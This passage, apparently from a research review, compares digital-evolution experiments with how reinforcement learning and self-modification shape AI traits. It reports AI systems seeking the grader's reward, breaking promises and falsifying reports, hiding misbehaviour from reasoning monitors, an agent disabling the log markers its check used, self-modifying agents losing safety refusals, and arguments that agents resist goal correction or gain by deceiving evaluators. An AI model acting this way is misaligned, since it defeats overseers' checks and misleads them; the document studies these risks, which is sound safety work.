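| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Suggestions that are right 25 per cent of the time carry no information, because a random guess is right just as often. Deference became dominant only where copying earned more than guessing. The covariance estimate differed from the measured change by less than 0.016, averaged over the runs in each condition.

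Copying the suggestions was a poor strategy in the long run. Models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99 per cent of the test questions correctly, whereas a model that always copied would be right at most 90 per cent of the time. The training method may explain why copying could persist anyway. Once a model copies every suggestion, all eight responses to a question give the same answer and earn the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so training does not select for doing the arithmetic. Evolution also needs variation, but in Avida replication errors keep supplying it after a population has become uniform.

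This experiment probably does not show hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues compare their subject to the long-tailed widowbird, whose tail attracts mates without directly improving survival. But the suggestions were right three times in four, so copying them usually produced correct answers, and deference itself earned the reward. Deference here more closely resembles the guessing programs in the early version of Avida, which collected the reward for logic functions without computing them.

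A second experiment is better evidence of hitchhiking. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems for 20 updates and followed 15 features of its internal activity. They had chosen the five features most common in correct answers, the five most common in wrong answers, and five with almost no relation to correctness. The first group generally rose, the second generally fell, and the third changed little. They measured the features in a layer that training left unchanged, which kept the transmission term at zero. But correctness continued to improve after the features levelled off around the third to fifth update, so a feature's initial correlation with correctness predicted the direction of its change better than the eventual size.

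Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response shows an unwanted trait. In Avida, penalties removed OR from every population, but a penalty acts only on what the measurement detects. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment that penalized misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. As in Ofria's test for faster mutants, selection favoured passing the test without changing the underlying behaviour.

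### Predicting what training will amplify

A forecast needs an assumption about how a trait's advantage will behave over many updates. The simplest assumption is that it stays constant. The odds of the behaviour, meaning its probability divided by the probability of its absence, then grow by the same factor each time:

pₜ/(1 − pₜ) = (1 + s)ᵗ × p₀/(1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the starting frequency, s is the advantage and t is the number of updates. This is a simple form of the replicator equation used in biology. With an advantage of 5 per cent, a behaviour that starts in 1 per cent of responses reaches 57 per cent after 100 updates. One that starts in 0.01 per cent of responses reaches only 1.3 per cent, so the starting frequency can matter as much as the advantage.

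However, an advantage does not always stay constant. In the word-problem experiment, the internal features levelled off by about the fifth update while correctness was still improving. A forecast based on their early growth would have overestimated how far they would spread.

Rare behaviours are harder to predict because training can reinforce only what the model happens to do. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines a model that chooses tools for opening chests and can switch to a hammer when its default tool fails. The model first learned from examples. When one in 23 decisions in those examples was a switch, nine out of ten reinforcement-learning runs with small groups learned to use switching well. Training closed 83 per cent of the gap between the model's behaviour and the best possible policy. Which runs succeeded seemed to be a matter of chance.

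The size of a run affects which rare behaviours it can reinforce. Each run in the hint experiment used 12,800 responses, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses would have about a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing at all. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which the company's language model, with about 501 billion parameters, generated more than 100 million responses over four weeks. The same behaviour should appear about 100 times in a run of that size, so a small experiment can miss a trait that a full-scale run would amplify. Reflection found that the model's capabilities kept improving with added computation and showed no sign of a plateau, which gives developers a reason to make such runs larger still.

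Geodesic, a research group, uses a toy model to illustrate how strategies that are already common can become more so, a pattern it calls "rich-get-richer". The group therefore focuses on the properties a model has before heavy reinforcement learning begins. The same pattern may explain why some runs in the hint experiment learned to copy while others, trained on the same questions, did not. It suggests that a designer should make a desired trait common at the start of training, which may otherwise settle on an alternative that scores just as well.

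### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

An especially important trait is the tendency to do whatever the grader seems to reward, even when the developer wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model can earn high rewards without reward-seeking, which requires it to represent its grader and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Ofria's organisms evaded his test without representing it.

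Ordinary tests have trouble detecting reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way and score equally well. Training on such cases therefore does not select against reward-seeking.

The researchers therefore changed what models learned about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote code in the style the grader preferred in their documents, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because the model might have recognized the prompt as a test.

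They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader's preferences more strongly when these conflicted with European law or with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, so later versions had not just become more responsive to invented documents in general.

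The researchers also tested the honesty of an early and a late version of the model. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using it.

| Version | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

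The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Even before it was trained on the documents, the late version had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty therefore changed its behaviour most, which means its honesty depended on the proxy. The gap widened similarly in a second test, in which models could falsify regulatory reports.

The evidence is strong for some tasks but weaker on two of the four main coding evaluations, where the rise was smaller and, for some pairs of authorities, uncertain or slightly reversed. Højmark and colleagues concluded that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning in later versions explained the result. Separate models that others had trained to exploit flaws in their tests were also more sensitive to the grader. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage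 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified version, and in another it was 15, compared with 2.

However, all four versions of o3 come from one run, so the trend may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate, but Olmo 3 differs from o3 in too many ways to tell why.

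### Strategies that work everywhere

One possible cause is the variety of training tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one of them, since every training environment has a grader.

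A hypothetical calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a trick that works only there or with a general strategy that works everywhere. The trick starts out 100 times as common as the general strategy. Each update multiplies by 1.1 the weight of any strategy it rewards, and training lasts 100 updates.

| Environments | Updates that strengthen each trick | Updates that strengthen the general strategy | Final ratio of general strategy to trick |
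|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 53 to 1 |

The general strategy's share does not grow when there is one environment, but it reaches about 98 per cent when there are ten. It grows even though the strategy is never more successful than the tricks, because every update strengthens the strategy and only a tenth of the updates strengthen each trick.

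*Physics of RL* explores this possibility in another toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly straight when starting probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The argument depends on how far learning in one environment carries over to others. If reasoning about the grader in a coding task did nothing to encourage it in a medical one, the general strategy would have to spread separately in each. The strategy also has to be common enough at the start for training to sample it.

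Varied training could spread honesty as well as reward-seeking if graders rewarded honesty everywhere, and developers commonly use it to make good behaviour general. But honesty loses ground wherever a flawed grader scores a convincing false answer above an honest one, while reward-seeking earns the reward whether or not the grader is flawed. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a wider range of training tasks will not necessarily remove reward-seeking.

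### Traits that developers reward deliberately

Rewarding good behaviour directly can work quite well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, rewarding traits that included truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). OpenAI reports that this can improve results on dozens of benchmarks, and that the gains extended beyond the areas used in training and held up under adversarial pressure.

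Shared weights seem to have helped here, since rewarding a trait in some situations also strengthened it in others. In Avida, rewarding organisms for performing EQU does not strengthen their ability to perform XOR unless the two functions happen to share code.

The effect appears to vary between models. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the core experiment with their own data because OpenAI had not released the details of its data. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect their synthetic data was not good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room for improvement.

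Their replication tested robustness by prompting the model to adopt an adversarial persona. This is a valuable test of whether a trait survives hostile instructions, but a trait could pass it and still disappear after further training. In Nelson and Sanford's terms, an experiment that rewards a trait and then tests for it shows whether a population can gain the trait, but not whether the population can keep it when the reward is weaker.

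In an equivalent of Ostrowski's experiment, researchers would establish honesty in a language model with one set of rewards, stop rewarding it, and then train the model on coding or mathematics for a long time. They could measure honesty at intervals instead of only at the end. They would also need to distinguish training in which honesty has no effect on the reward from training in which dishonesty is rewarded. In Avida, shared code protected OR almost perfectly when it was no longer rewarded, but not at all when it was penalized. Shared weights might protect honesty in a similar way, although a gradient can change many weights at once and so may separate two traits faster than mutations do.

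### Selection among deployed copies

Selection can continue after training, when developers and customers decide which systems to keep using. Brennan and colleagues model this with a lineage of AI agents, which could be the running copies of a model family or successive versions of one system. In each generation, every agent must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct that forbids it. Agents that take the rewarded action are copied, and the rest are discarded.

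In their example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. In any generation, the rewarded action is the same for every copy. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy does so, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards good conduct, which happens after five generations on average.

The lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent follow the rule. Each copy then succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but some copies survive in every generation. If 95 per cent chose the task, the lineage's typical growth per generation would be about 13 per cent lower. The proportions that maximize growth match how often each action is rewarded, which is called probability matching.

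The result depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy had its own customer, and the customers judged independently, always choosing the task would be best. When the risk is shared in half of the generations, it is best to choose the task 88 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning usually averages over many separately graded responses, so it tends to favour the single best action. In the chest experiment, before reinforcement learning, the model used the hammer about as often as the hammer was likely to be right. It chose the hammer 22 per cent of the time after a reliable rule had failed once, and 56 per cent after it had failed twice. Reinforcement learning changed those figures to 10 and 77 per cent, closer to always taking the better bet.

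The model of deployed copies also assumes that the lineages being compared differ in some way that copying preserves. If a company replaces one running copy of a model with another that has the same weights, memories and instructions, no selection has occurred. Selection requires copies that differ in at least one of these, or a choice between competing models.

Brennan and colleagues then ask what happens when an agent learns how to behave from experience. Their agent counts how often the environment has rewarded each action in each situation and chooses actions in proportion to those counts. They call this learning "socialization" when people supply the rewards. Afterwards the agent may enter a "sandbox", a training environment that rewards only the task.

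A simple version of their counting rule shows how long the learned conduct lasts. If an agent begins with one imaginary reward for each action and then receives 100 rewards for good conduct, it chooses the task with probability 1/102, or about 1 per cent. After ten rewards for the task in the sandbox, the probability is 11/112, or about 10 per cent, and after 100 it is one half. An agent that started with 1,000 rewards for good conduct would need 1,000 in the sandbox to reach one half. More experience makes the trait proportionally harder to reverse, but violations become more frequent long before the agent prefers the task.

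Limited memory removes most of this protection. If the agent remembered only its last 50 rewards, 25 from the sandbox would bring it to one half, however long its earlier socialization had lasted. Language models do not keep explicit counts, and it is unclear whether their weights behave more like a long memory or a short one. Brennan and colleagues find that memory matters in small neural networks too, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

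A rule that the agent can never break would survive any amount of sandbox training. Brennan and colleagues favour such prohibitions where one violation could end a deployment. Giving good conduct a fixed weight is less secure, because a valuable enough task can outweigh it. But a prohibition also stays in force when it is mistaken. In their model, a lineage that completely rules out an action dies out the first time the environment rewards that action.

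## AI systems that modify themselves or design their successors

Copying errors in Avida are random, but an AI agent that edits its own code or designs a successor can choose which changes to make, predict their effects and reject those it doesn't want. It could pass on a designed trait intact or even strengthen it. It could also remove the trait in a single step that random copying errors would hardly ever produce.

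The outcome depends on what the agent aims at and how well it predicts. Theorists have mostly analysed agents that predict perfectly, while experimenters have used agents built on language models, which predict imperfectly.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions, the numerical scales on which they rank outcomes. He summarised the reasoning in a talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A change to an agent's own software affects everything it does afterwards, so a better planning algorithm will serve its present goals forever, but a small change to those goals could make it act against them forever. An agent that judges changes by its present goals will therefore study itself carefully before changing anything, and will leave its goals alone. In his example,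 an agent that loves books would avoid any change that made it want to burn them.

Omohundro argues that evolution can act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, while an agent that examines its own design can also remove weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. No digital organism could do this, so digital evolution experiments can't test his argument.

He allows three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own contents, or take up so much storage that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might gain by adding a desire for revenge and showing it to an opponent as a deterrent. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, adds cases in which refusing to change goals would be worse. A system facing destruction might accept new goals that preserve some of the old ones, and a very poor one might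 accept payment to promote a marketer's products. Breeder selection could make such cases common. If an agent expects people to delete it unless its goals change, its present goals may give it a reason to accept a partial change, or to pretend to.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses two things at every step: an action in the world, and the utility function or decision rule it will use next. They compare three kinds of agent:

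- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but predicts its later actions as if editing itself would not change them.
- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and predicts that its later self will act on the edited one.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that sets its utility to the maximum, 1, whatever happens. Suppose that good play yields an average utility of 0.6 per step, aimless play yields 0.1, and utility k steps ahead is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ. Playing well forever is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6.

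| Agent | Value of leaving the utility function alone | Value of using the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Uses it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Leaves it alone |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well either way. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from its current move and another 0.9 from aimless play afterwards.

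To keep its goals, an agent must thus foresee the effects of modifying itself and judge those effects by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal decision rule, every later rule it adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

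The theorem covers only the utility function that the designer wrote, which may be only a proxy for the designed goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist having a mistaken utility function corrected. An agent meant to learn better values over time might edit itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. The proof assumes that the agent optimises perfectly and knows what each self-modification will do, and no system built on a language model comes close to meeting those assumptions.

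### A tree of possible designs

The theory of goal preservation considers a single agent, whereas Harris models a population of programs that design their successors. The model represents possible programs as a tree, in which each program branches to the successors it might design. Branches never rejoin, because a redesign can be so extensive that returning to an earlier program is practically impossible. In Avida, by contrast, a later mutation can reverse an earlier one.

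People control each program's fitness, meaning the resources they give to its descendants, but they don't control which successors it designs. In each generation, the amount of a successor equals the amount of its parent, multiplied by the parent's fitness and by the probability that the parent designs that successor.

Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. People can favour good designs only if some program produces them, so if every program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, average fitness falls forever.

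A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, which is roughly the factor by which its lineage grows per generation over many generations. If one unit of a program has Z(s) units of descendants after s generations, the lineage exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s increases.

In a small hypothetical tree, the first program has a fitness of 1 and designs A and B with equal probability. A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. In generation 1, A and B each have 0.5 units. In generation 2, A has 1 unit of successors and B has 0.6. After that, A's line stays at 1 unit, while B's grows by 20 per cent per generation and overtakes it in generation 5. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.2 for B, so A's share of the population eventually approaches zero, even though A was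 the fittest program in the tree.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), is already designed to select for long-run success. It guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole clade (an ancestor and its descendants) is.

A program's descendants can't have a higher lineage exponent than the program itself, because their descendants are also part of its lineage. In an example by Harris, each program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit, and the change in fitness halves with each generation. Starting from a fitness of 1, the first step leads to 1.5 or 0.5, and the next adds or subtracts 0.25. A line that takes one step down can never catch up with the line that always steps up, and its share of the population shrinks towards zero.

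The model also shows that selection can eliminate goals even when agents pass them on perfectly to every successor. Suppose that lineages with the original goals grow by 10 per cent per generation and lineages with altered goals grow by 20 per cent. If both groups start with equal shares of the population, the lineages with the original goals will make up only about 1.3 per cent of it after 50 generations.

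### Locked copies

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and designs only further locked copies.

In the small tree, suppose that a tenth of A's successors are locked copies with a fitness of 2.

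| Generation | Average fitness without locking | Average fitness with locking | Locked copies' share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.37 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.90 | 88% |
| 20 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 99.9% |

Without locking, average fitness drops after the first generation and then climbs towards 1.2. With locking, the copies of A double every generation and soon outnumber everything else. Letting the other programs also make locked copies would change these figures very little.

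Average fitness may keep fluctuating even if a fixed fraction of each program's successors are at least as fit as the program itself, because those successors can have poor offspring of their own. Locking also doesn't guarantee convergence when fitness has no upper limit, because new programs can keep overtaking the locked copies, and a large fraction of each new program's successors may be useless.

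Developers could easily meet part of the locking condition by keeping old versions and continuing to run them. But the condition also assumes that a program's fitness never changes, which is harder to satisfy. Developers usually judge a system against its current rivals and retire it when something better appears, so an exact copy of last year's best model may receive few resources this year. Locking also preserves everything about a program, including any exploit that earned its high score.

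### When deception earns resources

Harris models deception by adding two sources of fitness, one from genuine capability and one from misleading the people who evaluate the system. Under locking and bounded fitness, both rise to their highest reachable values, because the fittest possible program is as capable and as deceptive as it can be.

Suppose that capability alone gives a program a fitness of 2, and deception adds 0.5. Locked deceptive programs then multiply 25 per cent faster than equally capable honest ones. If they start at one for every 100 honest programs, they become the majority after 21 generations. If deception added only 0.01, that would take more than 900 generations. The theorem describes the eventual outcome, which is the same in both cases, but in the second case a developer might have replaced the whole system long before deceptive programs became the majority.

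The result also assumes that capability and deception vary independently. If deceptive programs could reach a capability of only 1.4, their total fitness would be 1.9, and honest programs would win. But it seems at least as likely that more capable systems would be better at misleading people. Evaluators who caught and penalised deception would also change the outcome, as in Eicher's simulation.

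Harris suggests allocating resources by objective criteria, such as scores on a computational task, instead of human judgement. Systems would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators, though he acknowledges that they might still exploit the test. Ofria's organisms evaded an automatic test that involved no human judge, so Harris's proposal addresses only one form of subversion. It also works best for traits that are easy to score, and honesty and caution are often hard to score.

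Even a population at maximum fitness may not serve people well. Harris shows that if a program's average usefulness varies smoothly with its fitness and stays between fixed upper and lower limits, the expected usefulness of the population approaches that of programs at maximum fitness. This guarantee no longer holds if one badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, because such programs can keep appearing even as they become very rare.

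### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Each of their agents consists of a language model and the code around it, including tools, prompts and working procedures. The agents can rewrite this code but not the model itself. The process starts with one agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

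1. The software picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. The parent analyses logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and adds it to its own code.
3. The software tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the software discards it.

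After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Improvements included more precise file editing and trying a task several times before choosing a solution. These changes also helped with a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

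The archive has some of the benefits of locking. An archived agent never changes and can always be chosen as a parent, so a bad edit can't destroy what earlier agents could do. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, bad edits made later progress harder. In a separate comparison, the original agent made every modification, and scores improved at first but soon levelled off. This suggests that agents became better at modifying code as they improved.

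The process absolutely protects only one trait, the ability to edit code. Other traits last only if they help with the tests or no edit removes them. The agents couldn't change how the software chose parents or maintained the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that other systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

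Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the main runs, but a further experiment produced a clear case of subversion. Their language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. To reduce this, they scored agents from 0 to 2 for avoiding these fake calls and using tools properly. Real tool calls left special markers in the log, and the scoring software checked the model's own text for those markers to detect fakes.

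One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing invented tool calls from the output. Another got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications to its lineage. It had stopped recording the markers the check relied on, against its instructions, so the check no longer worked and the model could go on inventing tool calls.

The scoring code was hidden from the agents, and the comments in the edit describe it as a change of log format, so the edit alone doesn't show whether the agent was trying to defeat the check. Zhang and colleagues found, however, that agents exploited the score more often when they could see the scoring code. Either way, a single edit created the exploit, so selection was not needed to produce it. The perfect score then made that agent a more likely parent, which would have helped the exploit spread. The test was fully automatic, the kind of criterion Harris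 recommends.

### Safety before and after self-modification

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how agents' safety changes when they improve themselves at other tasks. They use "misevolution" for any self-improvement that leads to unintended harm, whether or not selection is involved. In two experiments, they gave agents the same set of harmful coding requests before and after the agents changed.

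| What changed | How changes were kept | Requests refused | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (AFlow) | Best coding score after 20 rounds | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Lessons accumulated over three rounds | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |

Selection contributed to the first loss. AFlow searches for the arrangement of steps that solves the most coding problems. The winning arrangement generated three answers and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. Selection kept the step for its coding results, and safety declined as a side effect, just as beneficial mutations eliminated functions in Ostrowski's experiment.

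Self-training also involves selection, in this case among a model's responses. Shao and colleagues tested models that had set their own problems and learned from solving them. All of them became less safe, although their training data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers measured safety every ten steps during 200 steps of this training and found that it declined gradually. A separate agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

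These tests resemble Ostrowski's experiment, with safety as the unrewarded trait. However, some of the models were base models, which usually have little training in refusing requests. The results don't show whether losing caution helped the models solve problems or was a side effect of changes to shared weights. Additional safety training raised one model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original score.

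The loss in SE-Agent's memory experiment happened without selection. The agent summarised lessons from software tasks, and the researchers put those summaries in its prompt when they tested it. No versions competed, and the language model's weights stayed the same. In the Price equation, an agent that always has exactly one successor has a constant relative fitness, so the covariance is zero and any change comes from the transmission term. Rewarding safe versions more can't help when there is no selection between versions. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent.

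Accumulated memories can also change an agent's behavior suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed by the 60th conversation. The agent learned to pursue ratings as a proxy for good service, even though there was no population in which better-rated agents could spread.

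Shao and colleagues also had agents create tools for one task and reuse them in a more sensitive one. Across eight language models, an average of 65.5 per cent of cases were unsafe. Some tools had security flaws from the start, while others were sound but the agents later used them carelessly. Because the experiment had no earlier, safer version for comparison, it shows agents introducing flaws and carrying them forward, but not losing a trait they once had.

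### Tracing failures to self-made changes

An agent may fail a safety test for reasons unrelated to its own edits. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each self-modifying agent with an otherwise similar one that could not modify itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to email, medical appointments, finances and other records. After ordinary tasks and feedback, the self-modifying agent could change either its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then turned self-modification off and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely.

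Self-modification raised the agents' task completion from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. But the self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their partners failed none.

That contrast exaggerates the risk in ordinary use, because Das and colleagues had software repeatedly rewrite the tasks to find cases where the self-modifying agent failed and its partner did not. Across all the versions tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32 per cent) and their partners 833 times (24 per cent). This comparison is fairer, though the versions still came from a search for cases where only the self-modifying agent failed. It supports the conclusion that self-modification made failures more common, but it can't show how often they would happen in normal use.

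Many failures involved a useful local rule that the agent had made too general. One agent wrote an instruction to assume standard delegation limits whenever a task needed approval. Without checking, it later drafted an email telling a supplier's coordinator that internal approvals were complete. Another agent built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when hiding them should have been the default. Changes to tools led to failures in 55.8 per cent of tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for instructions and 37.1 per cent for memory.

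These losses came from edits that the agents accumulated, not from competition between agents. The researchers' search did involve selection, though, because it kept only the task histories that produced relevant edits. This affected which failures appear in the results, but it didn't create the unsafe rules.

For each failure, a language model also judged whether a particular edit was responsible. The paired comparison can't confirm that judgement, because it tests the effect of all the edits together. Das and colleagues say a more precise test would need two agents that differ in only one edit. This would be equivalent to a knockout map in Avida, with rules, memories and tools in place of instructions.

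None of these experiments directly tests Omohundro's prediction. The agents eroded traits that their developers wanted, but nobody established that the agents had goals of their own that those traits served. They behaved most like the ignorant agents described by Everitt and colleagues, adopting changes without considering how those changes would affect their later behaviour. Better prediction might reduce such accidents, but it would protect the designed goal only if that was the agent's own goal.

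A monitor can catch some failures before they do harm. Das and colleagues had one read the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, one of the three language models they tested. The monitor blocked 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It stopped about nine in ten harmful outputs caused by changes to instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those caused by changes to tools. A flaw inside a tool may leave no sign in the agent's reasoning and cause harm only when the tool runs.

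## Does the evidence from digital organisms carry over to AI?

The experiments on digital organisms suggest a general argument that AI systems will lose the goals their designers give them:

1. AI systems vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies.
2. What determines how many copies a system leaves differs from its designed goal.
3. Heritable changes to the systems' goals keep arising.
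4. Nobody detects and reverses these changes faster than they spread.

If all four premises are true, designed goals will eventually disappear or change. All four were true of the functions that Ostrowski stopped rewarding in Avida, and most of those functions decayed. For AI, the second premise is the most disputed, partly because people often combine this argument with the stronger claim that AI systems will evolve to be selfish. A system could lose its designed goal without becoming selfish.

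### Variation and inheritance in AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because they vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. Companies build many different systems, reuse old code, data and weights in new ones, and copy their rivals' successes. Hendrycks adds that literal reproduction isn't necessary, because the Price equation requires only some resemblance between successive versions. Avida meets much the same conditions, which *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* lists as replication, heritable variation and differential fitness.

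*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides some direct evidence of inheritance among AI models. The study covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. It traced which models developers had fine-tuned (trained further) from which, and compared the labels for each model's licence, languages and task. Models from the same family had more similar labels than random pairs did. Across about 320,000 parent–child pairs, the licence changed in 15 per cent and the task in 23 per cent. These labels don't describe how a model behaves, so the study shows variation and inheritance, but not that models inherit goals.

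Laufer and colleagues also found that sibling models were more alike than parent and child, because developers tended to change models in the same direction. Random changes would have made siblings less alike than parent and child. If every new model changed 15 per cent of its labels at random, it would share 85 per cent with its parent but only about 72 per cent (0.85 × 0.85) with a sibling. A single ordering of the tasks, from earlier to later in a lineage, accounted for 95 per cent of the changes in task.

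Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but consider those conditions very easy to meet. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring and nobody directs the process. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once and choose changes for their expected effects, so natural selection explains less of the outcome.

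The Hugging Face data support them on this point. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, also from Godfrey-Smith, which requires offspring to retain variation "without developmental bias". The labels show a strong bias. Selection can still act when that condition fails, but a trait can also change because developers push every descendant the same way, even if no model leaves more copies than another. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term. The first premise is therefore true, but it doesn't show that selection is the main force shaping AI systems.

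### People as breeders

According to Hendrycks, several traits could help an AI system spread without serving its users. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and one that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so the first may earn more for its owner. He also argues that competition has already eroded safety. He contrasts IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which followed rules that people could inspect, with language models, whose abilities developers often discover only after release.

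Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Hendrycks uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that AI evolves, then predicts the selfishness typical of blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces. Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient. By the usual biological criterion, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to build and release. Competition doesn't have to reward danger either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer because passengers and regulators demand it.

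They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

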